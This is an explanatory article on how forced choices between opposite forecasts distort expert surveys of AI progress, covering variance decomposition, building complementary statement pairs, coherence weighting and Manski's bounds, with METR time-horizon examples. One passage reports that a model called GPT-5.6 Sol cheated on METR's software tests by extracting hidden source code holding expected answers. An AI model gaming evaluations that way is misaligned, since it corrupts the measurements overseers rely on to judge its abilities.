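# Forced choices between opposite forecasts in expert surveys about AI progress

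## Expert forecasts and the formats in which they are asked

Expert surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) collect forecasts from people with professional knowledge of the field, including machine-learning researchers, economists, AI company staff and policy analysts. Survey designers ask them when machines will reach some level of ability, how widely people will use those machines, and how that use will affect work, science or security. Policymakers routinely consult such experts because most of these events are years away. Question formats vary considerably between surveys. Some survey designers ask for a probability or a date. Others offer a choice between two opposite statements, or a scale that runs from one outcome to its opposite, and then count how many experts are on each side.

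When a survey makes experts choose between opposite forecasts, the count of their answers is easy to misread. Suppose half of a panel picks "AI will do X by 2030" and the other half picks "AI will not do X by 2030". Whoever writes up the result will probably call the experts divided. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published a roughly similar result in 2026. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that 46% of respondents expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to remain with a few actors in 2035, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens. They call the experts "genuinely" split and think the split likely reflects "two incompatible views on how AI will develop".

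When experts must pick the likelier of two opposite forecasts, an even split can come from very different panels. In one panel of 100, 50 experts might think X is 95% likely and 50 think it is 5% likely. These two groups hold opposed beliefs and would bet heavily against each other. In another panel of 100, 50 might put X at 52% and 50 at 48%. For practical purposes, these experts all agree that nobody knows whether X will happen. Both panels would return 50 picks for each forecast.

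### Uncertainty within one expert, disagreement between several

Within-person uncertainty is how unsure one expert is, and an unsure expert gives a probability far from 0 and 1. Between-person disagreement is how much the probabilities given by different experts differ. A panel can have a lot of one and little of the other.

Three experts are enough to see this in numbers. In a cautious panel they put X at 45%, 50% and 55%. In an opinionated panel they put it at 5%, 50% and 95%. The average is 50% both times. For a yes-or-no event, p(1 − p) measures how unsure a person with probability p is: it is zero when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Writing p̄ for the panel's average probability and pᵢ for the probability of each expert, the total breaks up exactly:

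p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The average on the right is the within-person part and the variance is the between-person part. The total is 0.25 for both panels. In the cautious panel, 0.248 is within experts and 0.002 is between them. In the opinionated panel, 0.115 is within experts and 0.135 is between them, so disagreement makes up a little over half of the total. If the three experts must choose between "X will happen" and "X will not happen", both panels split two to one, with the expert at 50% choosing arbitrarily.

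*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between experts. The panel, known as LEAP, had 339 experts at the time. Across all the questions on which forecasters could express uncertainty, 49% of the variation lay within forecasters and 51% between them. The calculation rests on assumptions about each forecaster's full range of beliefs, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but only a large error would make either part negligible.

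On one of the panel's questions, a forced choice would have hidden that there were confident experts on both sides and a large group between them. Murphy and colleagues asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. (These are seven famous mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000.) The median expert said 60%, a quarter said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%. If the experts had been offered only "AI will" and "AI will not", and each had picked the outcome they thought likelier, between half and three quarters would have picked "AI will".

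### One question in six formats

For example, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, asked in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The question used a benchmark from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The median year was 2028 among superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 2037 among the general public.

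A hypothetical expert has settled beliefs about this. She sees a 40% chance that, at the end of 2030, the longest tasks AI can do at that success rate still take a human less than eight hours, a 35% chance that they take between eight and forty hours, and a 25% chance that they take longer. She therefore sees a 60% chance that AI reaches the eight-hour mark by then, and she thinks the chance passes 50% during 2029. The table shows six ways of asking her about these beliefs.

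| Format | Wording | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for a date | How likely is it that an AI model reaches the eight-hour mark by the end of 2030? | 60% |
| Date for a probability | By what year is there a 50% chance that an AI model has reached it? | 2029 |
| Agree or disagree | "An AI model will reach the eight-hour mark by the end of 2030." | Agree |
| Forced choice between two statements | "An AI model will reach it by the end of 2030", or "No AI model will reach it by the end of 2030"? | "An AI model will" |
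| Choice among scenarios | Which is most likely for the end of 2030: tasks under 8 hours, of 8 to 40 hours, or over 40 hours? | Under 8 hours |
| Bipolar slider | Where will AI stand at the end of 2030, from 0 ("short tasks only") to 100 ("tasks of a week or more")? | Perhaps 50, perhaps 60 |

Only the date and probability formats record a forecaster's uncertainty, and a single answer in either format gives just one point on a curve. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They therefore asked for three pairs of years and probabilities per milestone and fitted a curve through them. Half of the respondents got the probability format and half got the date format. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which covers a survey of AI researchers and the public, also uses both formats. The researchers' median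 probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034 was 25%, and their median year for a 50% chance was 2050, but neither figure can be derived from the other.

Respondents to agree-or-disagree statements don't give a probability. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues in which 36% of researchers from computational linguistics agreed, and 64% disagreed, that it is "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Two people who both put the chance at 5% could answer differently, one agreeing because they consider a 5% risk plausible and the other disagreeing because they take "plausible" to mean something nearer to "likely". It is therefore hard to tell how much of the split reflects disagreement about the risk itself.

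A forced choice is a question that the respondent must answer by picking one of the offered statements, with no neutral or "don't know" option. An expert who thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI model will do something would pick "An AI model will", and so would a colleague who thinks the chance is 99%.

The choice among scenarios produces the oddest result in the table. She selects "under 8 hours", the scenario of slowest progress, although she thinks it more likely than not that AI will pass eight hours. Her reasoning is sound because her 60% is split between two scenarios, neither of which exceeds the 40% she gives to "under 8 hours". A survey writer would count her among the optimists using the forced choice, but among the sceptics using the scenarios. The LEAP question about slow, moderate and rapid progress is similar, though panelists there spread percentages over the options.

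A bipolar slider is a scale, usually from 0 to 100, whose ends are labeled with opposite outcomes. It looks like a probability scale but doesn't necessarily work as one. A mark at 50 can mean that the expert expects an outcome halfway between the ends, thinks the two extremes are equally likely, or has no idea. The CFR respondents used a slider of this type to forecast the concentration of advanced AI.

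A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording or format when the matter asked about is the same or nearly so. Response pressure is the push to give a definite answer that the respondent would not have given unprompted. An opt-out is an answer such as "don't know", "neither" or "the question is badly posed". A single questionnaire can offer an opt-out on some questions but not others. In CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, one compulsory question about the AI landscape of 2035 ends with "Other (please specify)", while another, about how poorer countries might develop, has four answers and no opt-out.

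### Why AI forecasts are hard to check

AI forecasters mostly lack the correction that weather forecasters get the next day, so a badly worded question can do more harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly a system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a tolerable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance, with 2050 as the median year if it happens. Scoring those answers may take decades. No forecaster has a track record on AGI because it has not arrived, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked.

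Short-term forecasts can be checked against outcomes, sometimes quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, compared 421 people's forecasts for 2025 with the results. Most said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually not much, and many had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

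These results did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust. Respondents who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 performed about as well as those who expected it later, though one year of outcomes is a short test.

Experts can also give conflicting answers because they interpret the terms differently. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI or related concepts, from systems that can do most economically valuable work to systems that transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also distinguish between the date a capability first exists, the date people deploy it widely, and the date society changes. Two experts who expect the same future can therefore give opposite answers if one is thinking of what works in the laboratory and the other of effects on the labour market. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global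 Balance of Power*, acknowledge that the word "diffusion" may have caused a similar problem in the CFR survey. Careful drafting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Murphy and colleagues write detailed rules in advance for settling each question, yet they still had to drop one about AI in schools because so many panelists had misunderstood it. Definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement, however, since Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

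Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and only 7.6% of them said that they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. Many of the others presumably formed a view while reading the question, when its wording is most likely to influence them. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but lack deep knowledge of AI, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether forecasting skill or knowledge of AI matters more. Payment could encourage care, but most earlier surveys paid participants only for taking part, if at all. LEAP ties part of the reward to accuracy, which is possible only for questions that resolve in a reasonable time.

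Experts can misjudge what their colleagues think. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports that the AI researchers surveyed gave a median probability of 25% for 2034, but guessed, on average, that the median would be about 44%. Even readers who work in the field may therefore lack an accurate picture of expert opinion against which to check a headline saying that the field is divided.

An even split between opposite forecasts may reflect two camps with firm, incompatible beliefs. It may also come from unsure experts who hold middling probabilities and choose a side because of the wording, a slight lean, or the lack of any other answer. The LEAP figures make a mixture of the two likely for AI experts in general.

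There is little direct evidence on forced choices between opposite forecasts in surveys of AI experts. The cleanest test would give experts two statements about the same question and date, exactly one of which must come true, require them to pick one, and then ask for their probabilities. No published survey of AI experts seems to have done this. The available evidence comes from similar formats, such as scenario choices and sliders, and from research on how people make judgments and answer questions about subjects other than AI.

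## How a pair of opposite statements is built and checked for consistency

A mirrored pair is two forecasting statements on the same question and date that predict opposite outcomes. The statements are complements if exactly one of them must turn out true, as with "It will rain tomorrow" and "It will not rain tomorrow." They are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false because other outcomes lie between them. For example, "Tomorrow will be hot" and "Tomorrow will be cold" are both false if tomorrow is mild. If a survey forces an expert who expects a mild day to choose between these two, she must pick a statement she believes is false.

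### Fixing what the statements are about

Before writing either statement, a designer has to choose the quantity, the threshold, the date and the source that will settle the question. The eight-hour software tasks make a good example because METR publishes figures on them. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the model has an 80% chance of success. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for any task length. The designer can then write statement A: "By the end of 2030 METR will have reported a model with an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours."

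The "80%" is easy to leave out, but omitting it changes the answer a lot. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Eight hours was therefore less than one doubling away on the 50% measure but more than four doublings away on the 80% measure.

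METR also revises its methods. For version 1.1 of its measure, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. In a later note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A cut of that size would reduce a nine-hour horizon to just over seven hours, so the designer should state whether a figure still counts if METR later corrects it. The estimates are also imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Unless the designer specifies METR's central estimate, two people could look at the same result in 2030 and settle the question differently.

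Using a different source could change the answer even more. METR uses self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, and real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after he makes some adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times the OpenAI figure, or nearly nine hours. By those estimates AI has already passed eight hours, but by the OpenAI data it is still about five doublings short.

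The threshold should be far enough away that the outcome is still uncertain when the survey closes. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model at 3 hours 6 minutes. Experts who answered after that could base their forecasts on a figure about twice as high as the one earlier respondents had. A survey designer should therefore record when each person answers, and check on launch day that METR has not already published a result that makes the statement true.

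### Writing the opposite

The simplest way to write the opposite of A is to add "not": "By the end of 2030 METR will not have reported a model with an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours." A designer can test whether exactly one of the two must come true by listing possible outcomes, including awkward ones, and marking which statements would be true in each. The table does this for A, its complement and another possible opposite: "By the end of 2030 METR will have reported no model with an 80% time horizon above four hours."

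| What happens by the end of 2030 | A: at least eight hours | Complement: not at least eight hours | Contrary: none above four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's highest figure is 3.5 hours | False | True | True |
| METR's highest figure is 6 hours | False | True | False |
| METR's highest figure is 10 hours | True | False | False |
| METR stops measuring at 6 hours, and AI later passes 8 hours | False | True | False |

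In every row, exactly one of A and its complement is true. A and the four-hour statement are both false if METR's highest figure is six hours, because neither covers the range from four to eight hours. An expert who expects six hours would have to choose between a forecast she finds too optimistic and one she finds too pessimistic. The four-hour statement is also a weak alternative to A. METR had already reported just over three hours in May 2026, so the statement would be true only if progress almost stopped for more than four years. Many experts who doubt A would probably still choose A over the four-hour statement.

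Two statements can be true complements and still measure the wrong thing. In the last row of the table, AI has passed eight hours, yet the complement is true because METR has stopped measuring. This could realistically happen, since METR warns that it may skip some releases and publishes only estimates it can stand behind. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, which included extracting hidden source code with the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on that treatment, and that METR considered none of these values reliable. It is therefore debatable whether METR "reported" a time horizon for that model. The problem may grow, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026),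 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write for METR that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

Suppose an expert is 90% sure that AI will have the ability by 2030, but thinks there is only a two-in-three chance that METR will still be publishing such figures. If she treats these as independent, she gives A a 60% probability. A colleague who assumes METR will keep publishing but is much less sure about the technology might also say 60%. The designer could name a fallback source or have a panel of experts judge in 2030 what AI can do (intersubjective resolution). The designer could also begin both statements with "If METR is still publishing 80% time horizons at the end of 2030". Both are then void if METR stops, and otherwise exactly one is true.

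The position of the "not" also matters. "METR will have reported that no model has an 80% time horizon of eight hours" is not the opposite of A, because both are false if METR reports nothing. Pairs based on dates often have the same flaw. "METR will report such a model by the end of 2030" and "METR will first report such a model after 2030" are both false if METR never reports one.

### "Accelerate" and "plateau"

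Gaps are harder to notice when the statements contain no numbers. For example, "AI will accelerate" and "AI will plateau" omit steady progress and progress that slows without stopping, even though they sound like opposites.

"Accelerate" is also ambiguous. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, reports that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a one-hour horizon grows to two hours after seven months and four after fourteen. An expert could call this acceleration because each doubling adds more hours, or steady progress because the doubling time stays the same. Two experts who expect the same figures could therefore give opposite answers.

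Anthropic's definition is easier to check. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's safety policy sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. The complement is that Anthropic will not meet both conditions. This would be true if progress stopped, continued steadily, became one and a half times as fast, or even became three times as fast because of higher spending. People with very different expectations could agree with the complement, so reporting them all as expecting a plateau would be misleading.

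Even a clearly defined statement can be hard to judge true or false. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Naam gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times, just short of the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report, thinks Anthropic already seems to have crossed it.

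### Wording, order and who sees what

Once the logic is sound, the designer compares how the two statements read. If they differ only by "not", they match in length, tone and detail. But hurried readers may miss the "not", and disagreeing with a negative statement takes extra thought. The designer could avoid the word by writing "The highest 80% time horizon that METR reports by the end of 2030 will be under eight hours." Adding "still" after "will" would keep the logic but make the outcome sound like a disappointment.

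"AI will do a full day's programming on its own" is more vivid than A, but it's a different claim. METR's human times come from people with little or no background in the project, who usually need longer than someone already working on it. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. If the vivid sentence were paired with a dry statement about METR's figures, the two would differ in subject as well as tone.

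People may favour whichever statement they read first, so the designer shows statement A first to a random half of the sample and the opposite statement first to the other half. Suppose that 60% would choose A if order had no effect, and that appearing first adds five percentage points to a statement's share. A then gets 65% in one half and 55% in the other, a gap twice the size of the order effect. The average is 60%, so the effect cancels out in the total, though it still influences individual answers.

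In a forced choice, every expert has to see both statements. If experts rate the statements instead, by agreeing or disagreeing or by giving a probability, the designer can show each expert one or both. Rating both shows whether an expert's answers are consistent, but she may notice the connection and adjust her second answer to fit the first. Putting other questions in between can make this less likely. A split ballot prevents it by giving random parts of the sample different versions of a question, but then the designer can't check any one person's consistency, and each percentage comes from only half of the sample.

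### The surplus and the balanced estimate

Let p be the probability that an expert gives to A, and q the probability that she gives to its complement. These should add up to one. The surplus is the amount by which they exceed it:

surplus = p + q − 1

Her answer about the complement implies a probability of 1 − q for A. The balanced estimate is the average of this and her direct answer:

balanced estimate = (p + 1 − q) / 2

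If an expert gives statement A a probability of 0.60 and its complement 0.55, the two exceed 1 by a surplus of 0.15, and the balanced estimate for A is 0.525, the average of 0.60 and 1 − 0.55. A survey that included only one of the statements would have recorded her as leaning towards whichever one it included.

The same calculations work for a split ballot. Suppose 62% of one half of the experts agree with A and 53% of the other half agree with its complement. The surplus is 15 points and the balanced share is 54.5%. With 340 experts, about as many as LEAP had, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 10 points for the surplus and 5 points for the balanced share. The designer could be fairly confident that the format had inflated agreement, but could not be as confident that a majority leaned towards A.

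The balanced estimate relies on the bias being the same for both statements. Let t be the expert's real belief in A and b the amount by which she overstates each answer. Then p = t + b and q = 1 − t + b, so the surplus is 2b, and b cancels out of the balanced estimate, which equals t. In the example, she overstates each answer by 0.075.

If the biases are unequal, with a for statement A and b for its complement, the surplus is a + b and the balanced estimate is t + (a − b)/2. Her real belief would be 0.45 if all of the 0.15 surplus came from A, perhaps because of its wording, and 0.60 if it all came from the complement. As long as she understates neither answer, her real belief lies somewhere in that range, so it could be above or below one half.

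Biases in opposite directions are worse because they don't show up in the surplus. Suppose an expert thinks A is 50% likely, but flattering wording raises her answer for A by 0.10 and lowers her answer for the complement by 0.10, so she says 0.60 and 0.40. The surplus is zero, but the balanced estimate is wrong by 0.10. The designer therefore has to match the wording beforehand, because the arithmetic can't correct this error.

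Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, breaks the assumption in a more predictable way. Suppose that 80% of a panel believe A, and that 40% of those who ought to disagree with a statement agree with it anyway. Agreement with A rises by 8 points to 88%, because only 20% of the panel ought to disagree with it. Agreement with its complement rises by 32 points, from 20% to 52%. The balanced share is then 68%, below the true 80%. This kind of acquiescence always pulls the balanced share towards 50%, so a fairly united panel can appear divided even after the correction.

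In this simple model, the surplus, here 40 points, equals the share of disagreeing respondents who say they agree anyway. The designer can calculate the true share who agree with A by subtracting the surplus from the reported agreement with A and dividing by one minus the surplus: (0.88 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.80. For the panel with 62% and 53%, this gives 55.3% instead of 54.5%, so the choice of model matters little there.

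Neither score works for contraries. Suppose an expert believes there is a 60% chance that METR's highest figure will be at least eight hours, a 25% chance that it will be between four and eight, and a 15% chance that it will be four or less. She gives A 0.60 and the four-hour statement 0.15. Her surplus is −0.25, which only reflects the 25% chance that the figure falls between the two statements. Her balanced estimate for A is 0.725, although her answers are consistent and she believes the probability is 0.60. If she overstated her answers as 0.70 and 0.30, the surplus would be zero, so it would not reveal the error.

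### When one person rates both statements

An expert who agrees or disagrees with A and then with its complement can give four patterns of answers.

| A | Complement | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Disagree | She expects A |
| Disagree | Agree | She expects the complement |
| Agree | Agree | Acquiescence, an overlooked "not", or "agree" in the sense of "this could well happen" |
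| Disagree | Disagree | Real uncertainty, a high standard for agreeing, or an objection to the question |

An expert can agree with both statements, or disagree with both, without being irrational. Suppose one expert agrees with any forecast she considers at least 40% likely, while another agrees only with forecasts he considers at least 70% likely. If both think A has a 50% chance, she agrees with both statements and he disagrees with both. They hold the same belief about A but mean different things by "agree". Either pattern is therefore a reason to ask for probabilities. If an expert gives 0.9 to both A and its complement, the more likely explanation is that the expert misread a statement or wasn't paying attention. If the statements are contraries, which can both be false, disagreeing with both may be correct, as it would be for someone who expects METR's figure to reach six hours.

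If everyone in a split ballot had rated both statements, and had answered each as they would have on its own, the surplus would equal the share who agree with both minus the share who disagree with both. Very different panels can therefore produce the same surplus of 15 points. In one panel, 47% consistently expect A, 38% consistently expect its complement, and 15% agree with both. In another, 27% consistently expect A, 18% consistently expect its complement, 35% agree with both, and 20% disagree with both. In both panels, 62% agree with A and 53% agree with its complement. The balanced share is also 54.5% in both, because the formula assigns half of the inconsistent people to each side, but 55% of the second panel is inconsistent, compared with 15% of the first. A split ballot would give the same results for both panels, which is a good reason to show both statements to at least some of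 the sample.

### Giving more weight to consistent forecasters

Researchers have also used consistency to make forecasts more accurate. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability, for instance if the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008) point out in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* that simple averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question, which experts may fail to do.

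In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked forecasters for extra probabilities related to the event of interest. They used these to adjust each person's answers, and then to decide how much weight each person should get in the group's average. With data from two studies, they improved on an equally weighted average by 30% in the best case. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018) notes that this weighting improved accuracy beyond what the adjustment had already achieved.

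For a pair of complements, the adjustment can simply be the balanced estimate. Of all the pairs that add up to one, 0.525 and 0.475 have the smallest squared distance from 0.60 and 0.55. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (2024) discusses earlier work that used a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory. One version of it would give 0.526 here instead of 0.525, so the choice of measure makes little difference for probabilities near 0.5.

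In an invented example, three experts assign probabilities to A and its complement: 0.60 and 0.40, 0.90 and 0.50, and 0.30 and 0.70. The simple average for A is 0.60. The second expert's probabilities sum to 1.40, a surplus of 0.40, so the adjustment subtracts 0.20 from her probability for A, and the average falls to 0.53. If each expert's weight is one minus the surplus, her weight is 0.6 and the average falls further, to 0.51. This weighting rule is only an illustration, and a steeper one would reduce her influence more.

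Other studies favour the approach. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, applied a related method to nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than adjusting for coherence without weighting. Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, found that making judgments coherent always improved accuracy, and that more coherent people were more accurate to begin with. The extra burden on respondents can be small, as in *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting* (Olson and Karvetski, 2013), which asked for only two additional judgments for each probability of interest.

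Asking about the complement is not always enough. Some people say 50% when they mean that they have no idea, which Karvetski and colleagues call the "fifty–fifty blip". Someone who gives 50% to both A and its complement is coherent, whether or not she has thought about the question. The designer could also ask her how likely it is that METR's highest figure will be four hours or less, and how likely it is to be between four and eight. If she answers 50% to each of these as well, they add up to 100%, although she gave only 50% to eight hours or less. A thoughtful expert would more likely have divided that 50% between the two ranges.

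Nobody can yet check whether these gains carry over to long-range forecasts about AI. Coherence weighting also gives less influence to people whose own answers conflict. This may produce a better forecast, but those people may be the least sure what to think. Anyone reporting how divided the experts are should therefore publish the unweighted answers too.

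## What a forced choice reveals about an expert's probability

Checking a mirrored pair for consistency is easiest when experts give probabilities, but an expert who only picks a statement doesn't give a probability. Suppose statement A is that METR will have reported an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours by the end of 2030, and its complement is that METR will not have. The simplest assumption, called the threshold model, is that an expert picks A if she thinks it is more than 50% likely and the complement if she thinks A is less than 50% likely. At exactly 50% she has no reason to prefer either statement, so her pick is arbitrary.

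### From the share of picks to the average probability

In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1990, Manski (1989) calculated how much such answers can reveal. He focused on surveys that ask people to predict their own behaviour, such as whether they will have more children, but noted that most of his analysis also applies to other yes-or-no predictions, such as economists' forecasts of whether unemployment will rise. He deliberately assumed the best case, in which people know the true probability and report the more likely outcome.

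His reasoning carries over to a panel of experts. Let s be the share of the panel that picks A. Everyone who picks A gives it a probability between 0.5 and 1, and everyone else gives it a probability between 0 and 0.5. The panel's average is lowest if everyone who picks A is at 0.5 and everyone else is at 0. It is highest if everyone who picks A is at 1 and everyone else is at 0.5. Therefore:

s/2 ≤ average probability ≤ (1 + s)/2

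The share of experts who pick A only narrows their average probability for A to a range 0.5 wide. If 54% of a panel pick A, the average could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.77. For example, if 54 experts put A at 0.55 and 46 put it at 0.05, the average is 0.32, although most of them picked A. Even if 99 out of 100 pick A, the average could be slightly below one half.

The median probability is easier to infer. If 54% of the experts pick A, more than half of them give A a probability of at least 50%, so the median is also at least 50%. A survey writer can therefore report that most of the experts lean towards A, but not how strongly.

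Manski gives an example in which everyone has a 51% chance of doing something. Asked whether they expect to do it, all correctly say yes, but about half don't. An analyst who compared the 100% who said yes with the 51% who did it might wrongly conclude that people are bad at predicting their own behaviour. In an American fertility survey, 40.5% of women intended at the end of 1970 to have more children, but only 34.0% had any in the next five years. The researchers looked for reasons why the women had been wrong, but Manski points out that a gap of this size can appear even if every woman gave the best possible answer.

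The threshold may differ from one half. Manski assumes that being wrong in either direction is equally bad, but an expert who would rather raise a false alarm than dismiss a real danger might pick "AI will cause a disaster" at a probability of 30%. If the whole panel used that threshold and 54% chose that forecast, the panel's average probability would be between 0.16 and 0.68. An analyst who doesn't know the experts' thresholds can't calculate a useful range.

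Manski tested the model on Americans who finished high school in 1972. In late 1973 they said what they expected to be doing a year later. According to the model, at least half of those who expected to do something should have done it, and at most half of those who didn't expect to. This was true of work: 80% of the men who expected to have a job had one, compared with 42% of the men who didn't. But only 16% of the men who expected to take vocational or technical courses took them. The test was possible because thousands of people each had their own outcome. Statement A will have a single outcome for the whole panel, so a similar test on AI experts would need answers to many different questions.

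In *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, Juster (1966) argued that asking people whether they intend to buy something is a poor way to predict how many will buy it. He asked for the probability that they would buy it, and treated the average answer as a forecast of the purchase rate. Probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchases across households as intentions did. Juster attributes this largely to the people who did not intend to buy or didn't know, because their probabilities separated them into groups that bought at different rates. A forced choice in an AI survey may lose similar information about experts who pick the complement of A, since one might put A at 45% and another at 2%. According to Manski (2004), economists have increasingly asked for probabilities in their surveys since the early 1990s.

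### Three panels of 100 experts

The table compares three invented panels that follow the threshold model. For each panel, the formula from the introduction splits the variance of the outcome into within-person and between-person parts.

| Panel | Probabilities for A | Picks for A | Average probability | Within-person part | Between-person part | Between-person share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
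| Hesitant | 54 at 0.55, 46 at 0.45 | 54 | 0.504 | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 1% |
| Polarised | 54 at 0.95, 46 at 0.05 | 54 | 0.536 | 0.0475 | 0.2012 | 81% |
| Uniform | 100 at 0.55 | 100 | 0.550 | 0.2475 | 0 | 0% |

The hesitant and polarised panels both split 54 to 46, although disagreement accounts for almost none of the variance in the first and most of it in the second. The hesitant and uniform panels have very similar beliefs, yet the uniform panel is unanimous. The only difference is that 46 experts' probabilities are ten percentage points higher, which puts them on the other side of the threshold.

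A 54 to 46 split is compatible with any between-person share of the variance from almost zero to 100%. The share is almost zero if all 100 experts are very close to 50%, and it is 100% if 54 are certain of A and the other 46 are certain of its complement. Experts can also disagree about the probability of A when they all choose it. If 50 experts put A at 51% and 50 put it at 99%, everyone picks A, but 31% of the variance is between experts.

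Trends in the share picking A can be misleading too. Suppose a new result from METR raises every hesitant expert's probability by six points. The 46 who were at 0.45 are now at 0.51, so the share picking A jumps from 54% to 100%. Journalists would probably describe this as a dramatic change of mind. In the polarised panel, the same result would move the 46 sceptics from 0.05 to 0.11, but they would still pick the complement, so the split wouldn't change.

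Treating the share of picks as a probability is also risky. It works reasonably well for the hesitant and polarised panels, whose averages are close to 0.54, but only because of the numbers chosen. In the uniform panel, 100% of experts pick a statement that none of them considers more than 55% likely.

### How much accuracy a bare choice loses

Organisers of forecasting surveys often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an expert believes A has probability p and reports r, her expected score by her own lights is:

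p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term comes from her uncertainty, and she can't avoid it. The second term is zero if she reports what she believes, so she has a reason to be honest. If she gives A a probability of 0.55 and reports that, her expected score is 0.2475. If she has to pick, and the organiser scores her pick of A as a forecast of 100%, her expected score is 0.45.

| Her belief in A | She reports it | She reports 0.50 | She picks A, and the organiser scores this as 1 |
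|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.2475 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

An expert who gives one side a probability of 0.55 would score much better by answering 50% to every question than by picking a side. Picking a side only becomes better than a constant 50% when her probability is above 0.75. At 0.95, it scores almost as well as stating her probability. A forced choice therefore worsens the scores of unsure experts most, and the long-range questions AI surveys rely on are likely to have many of them.

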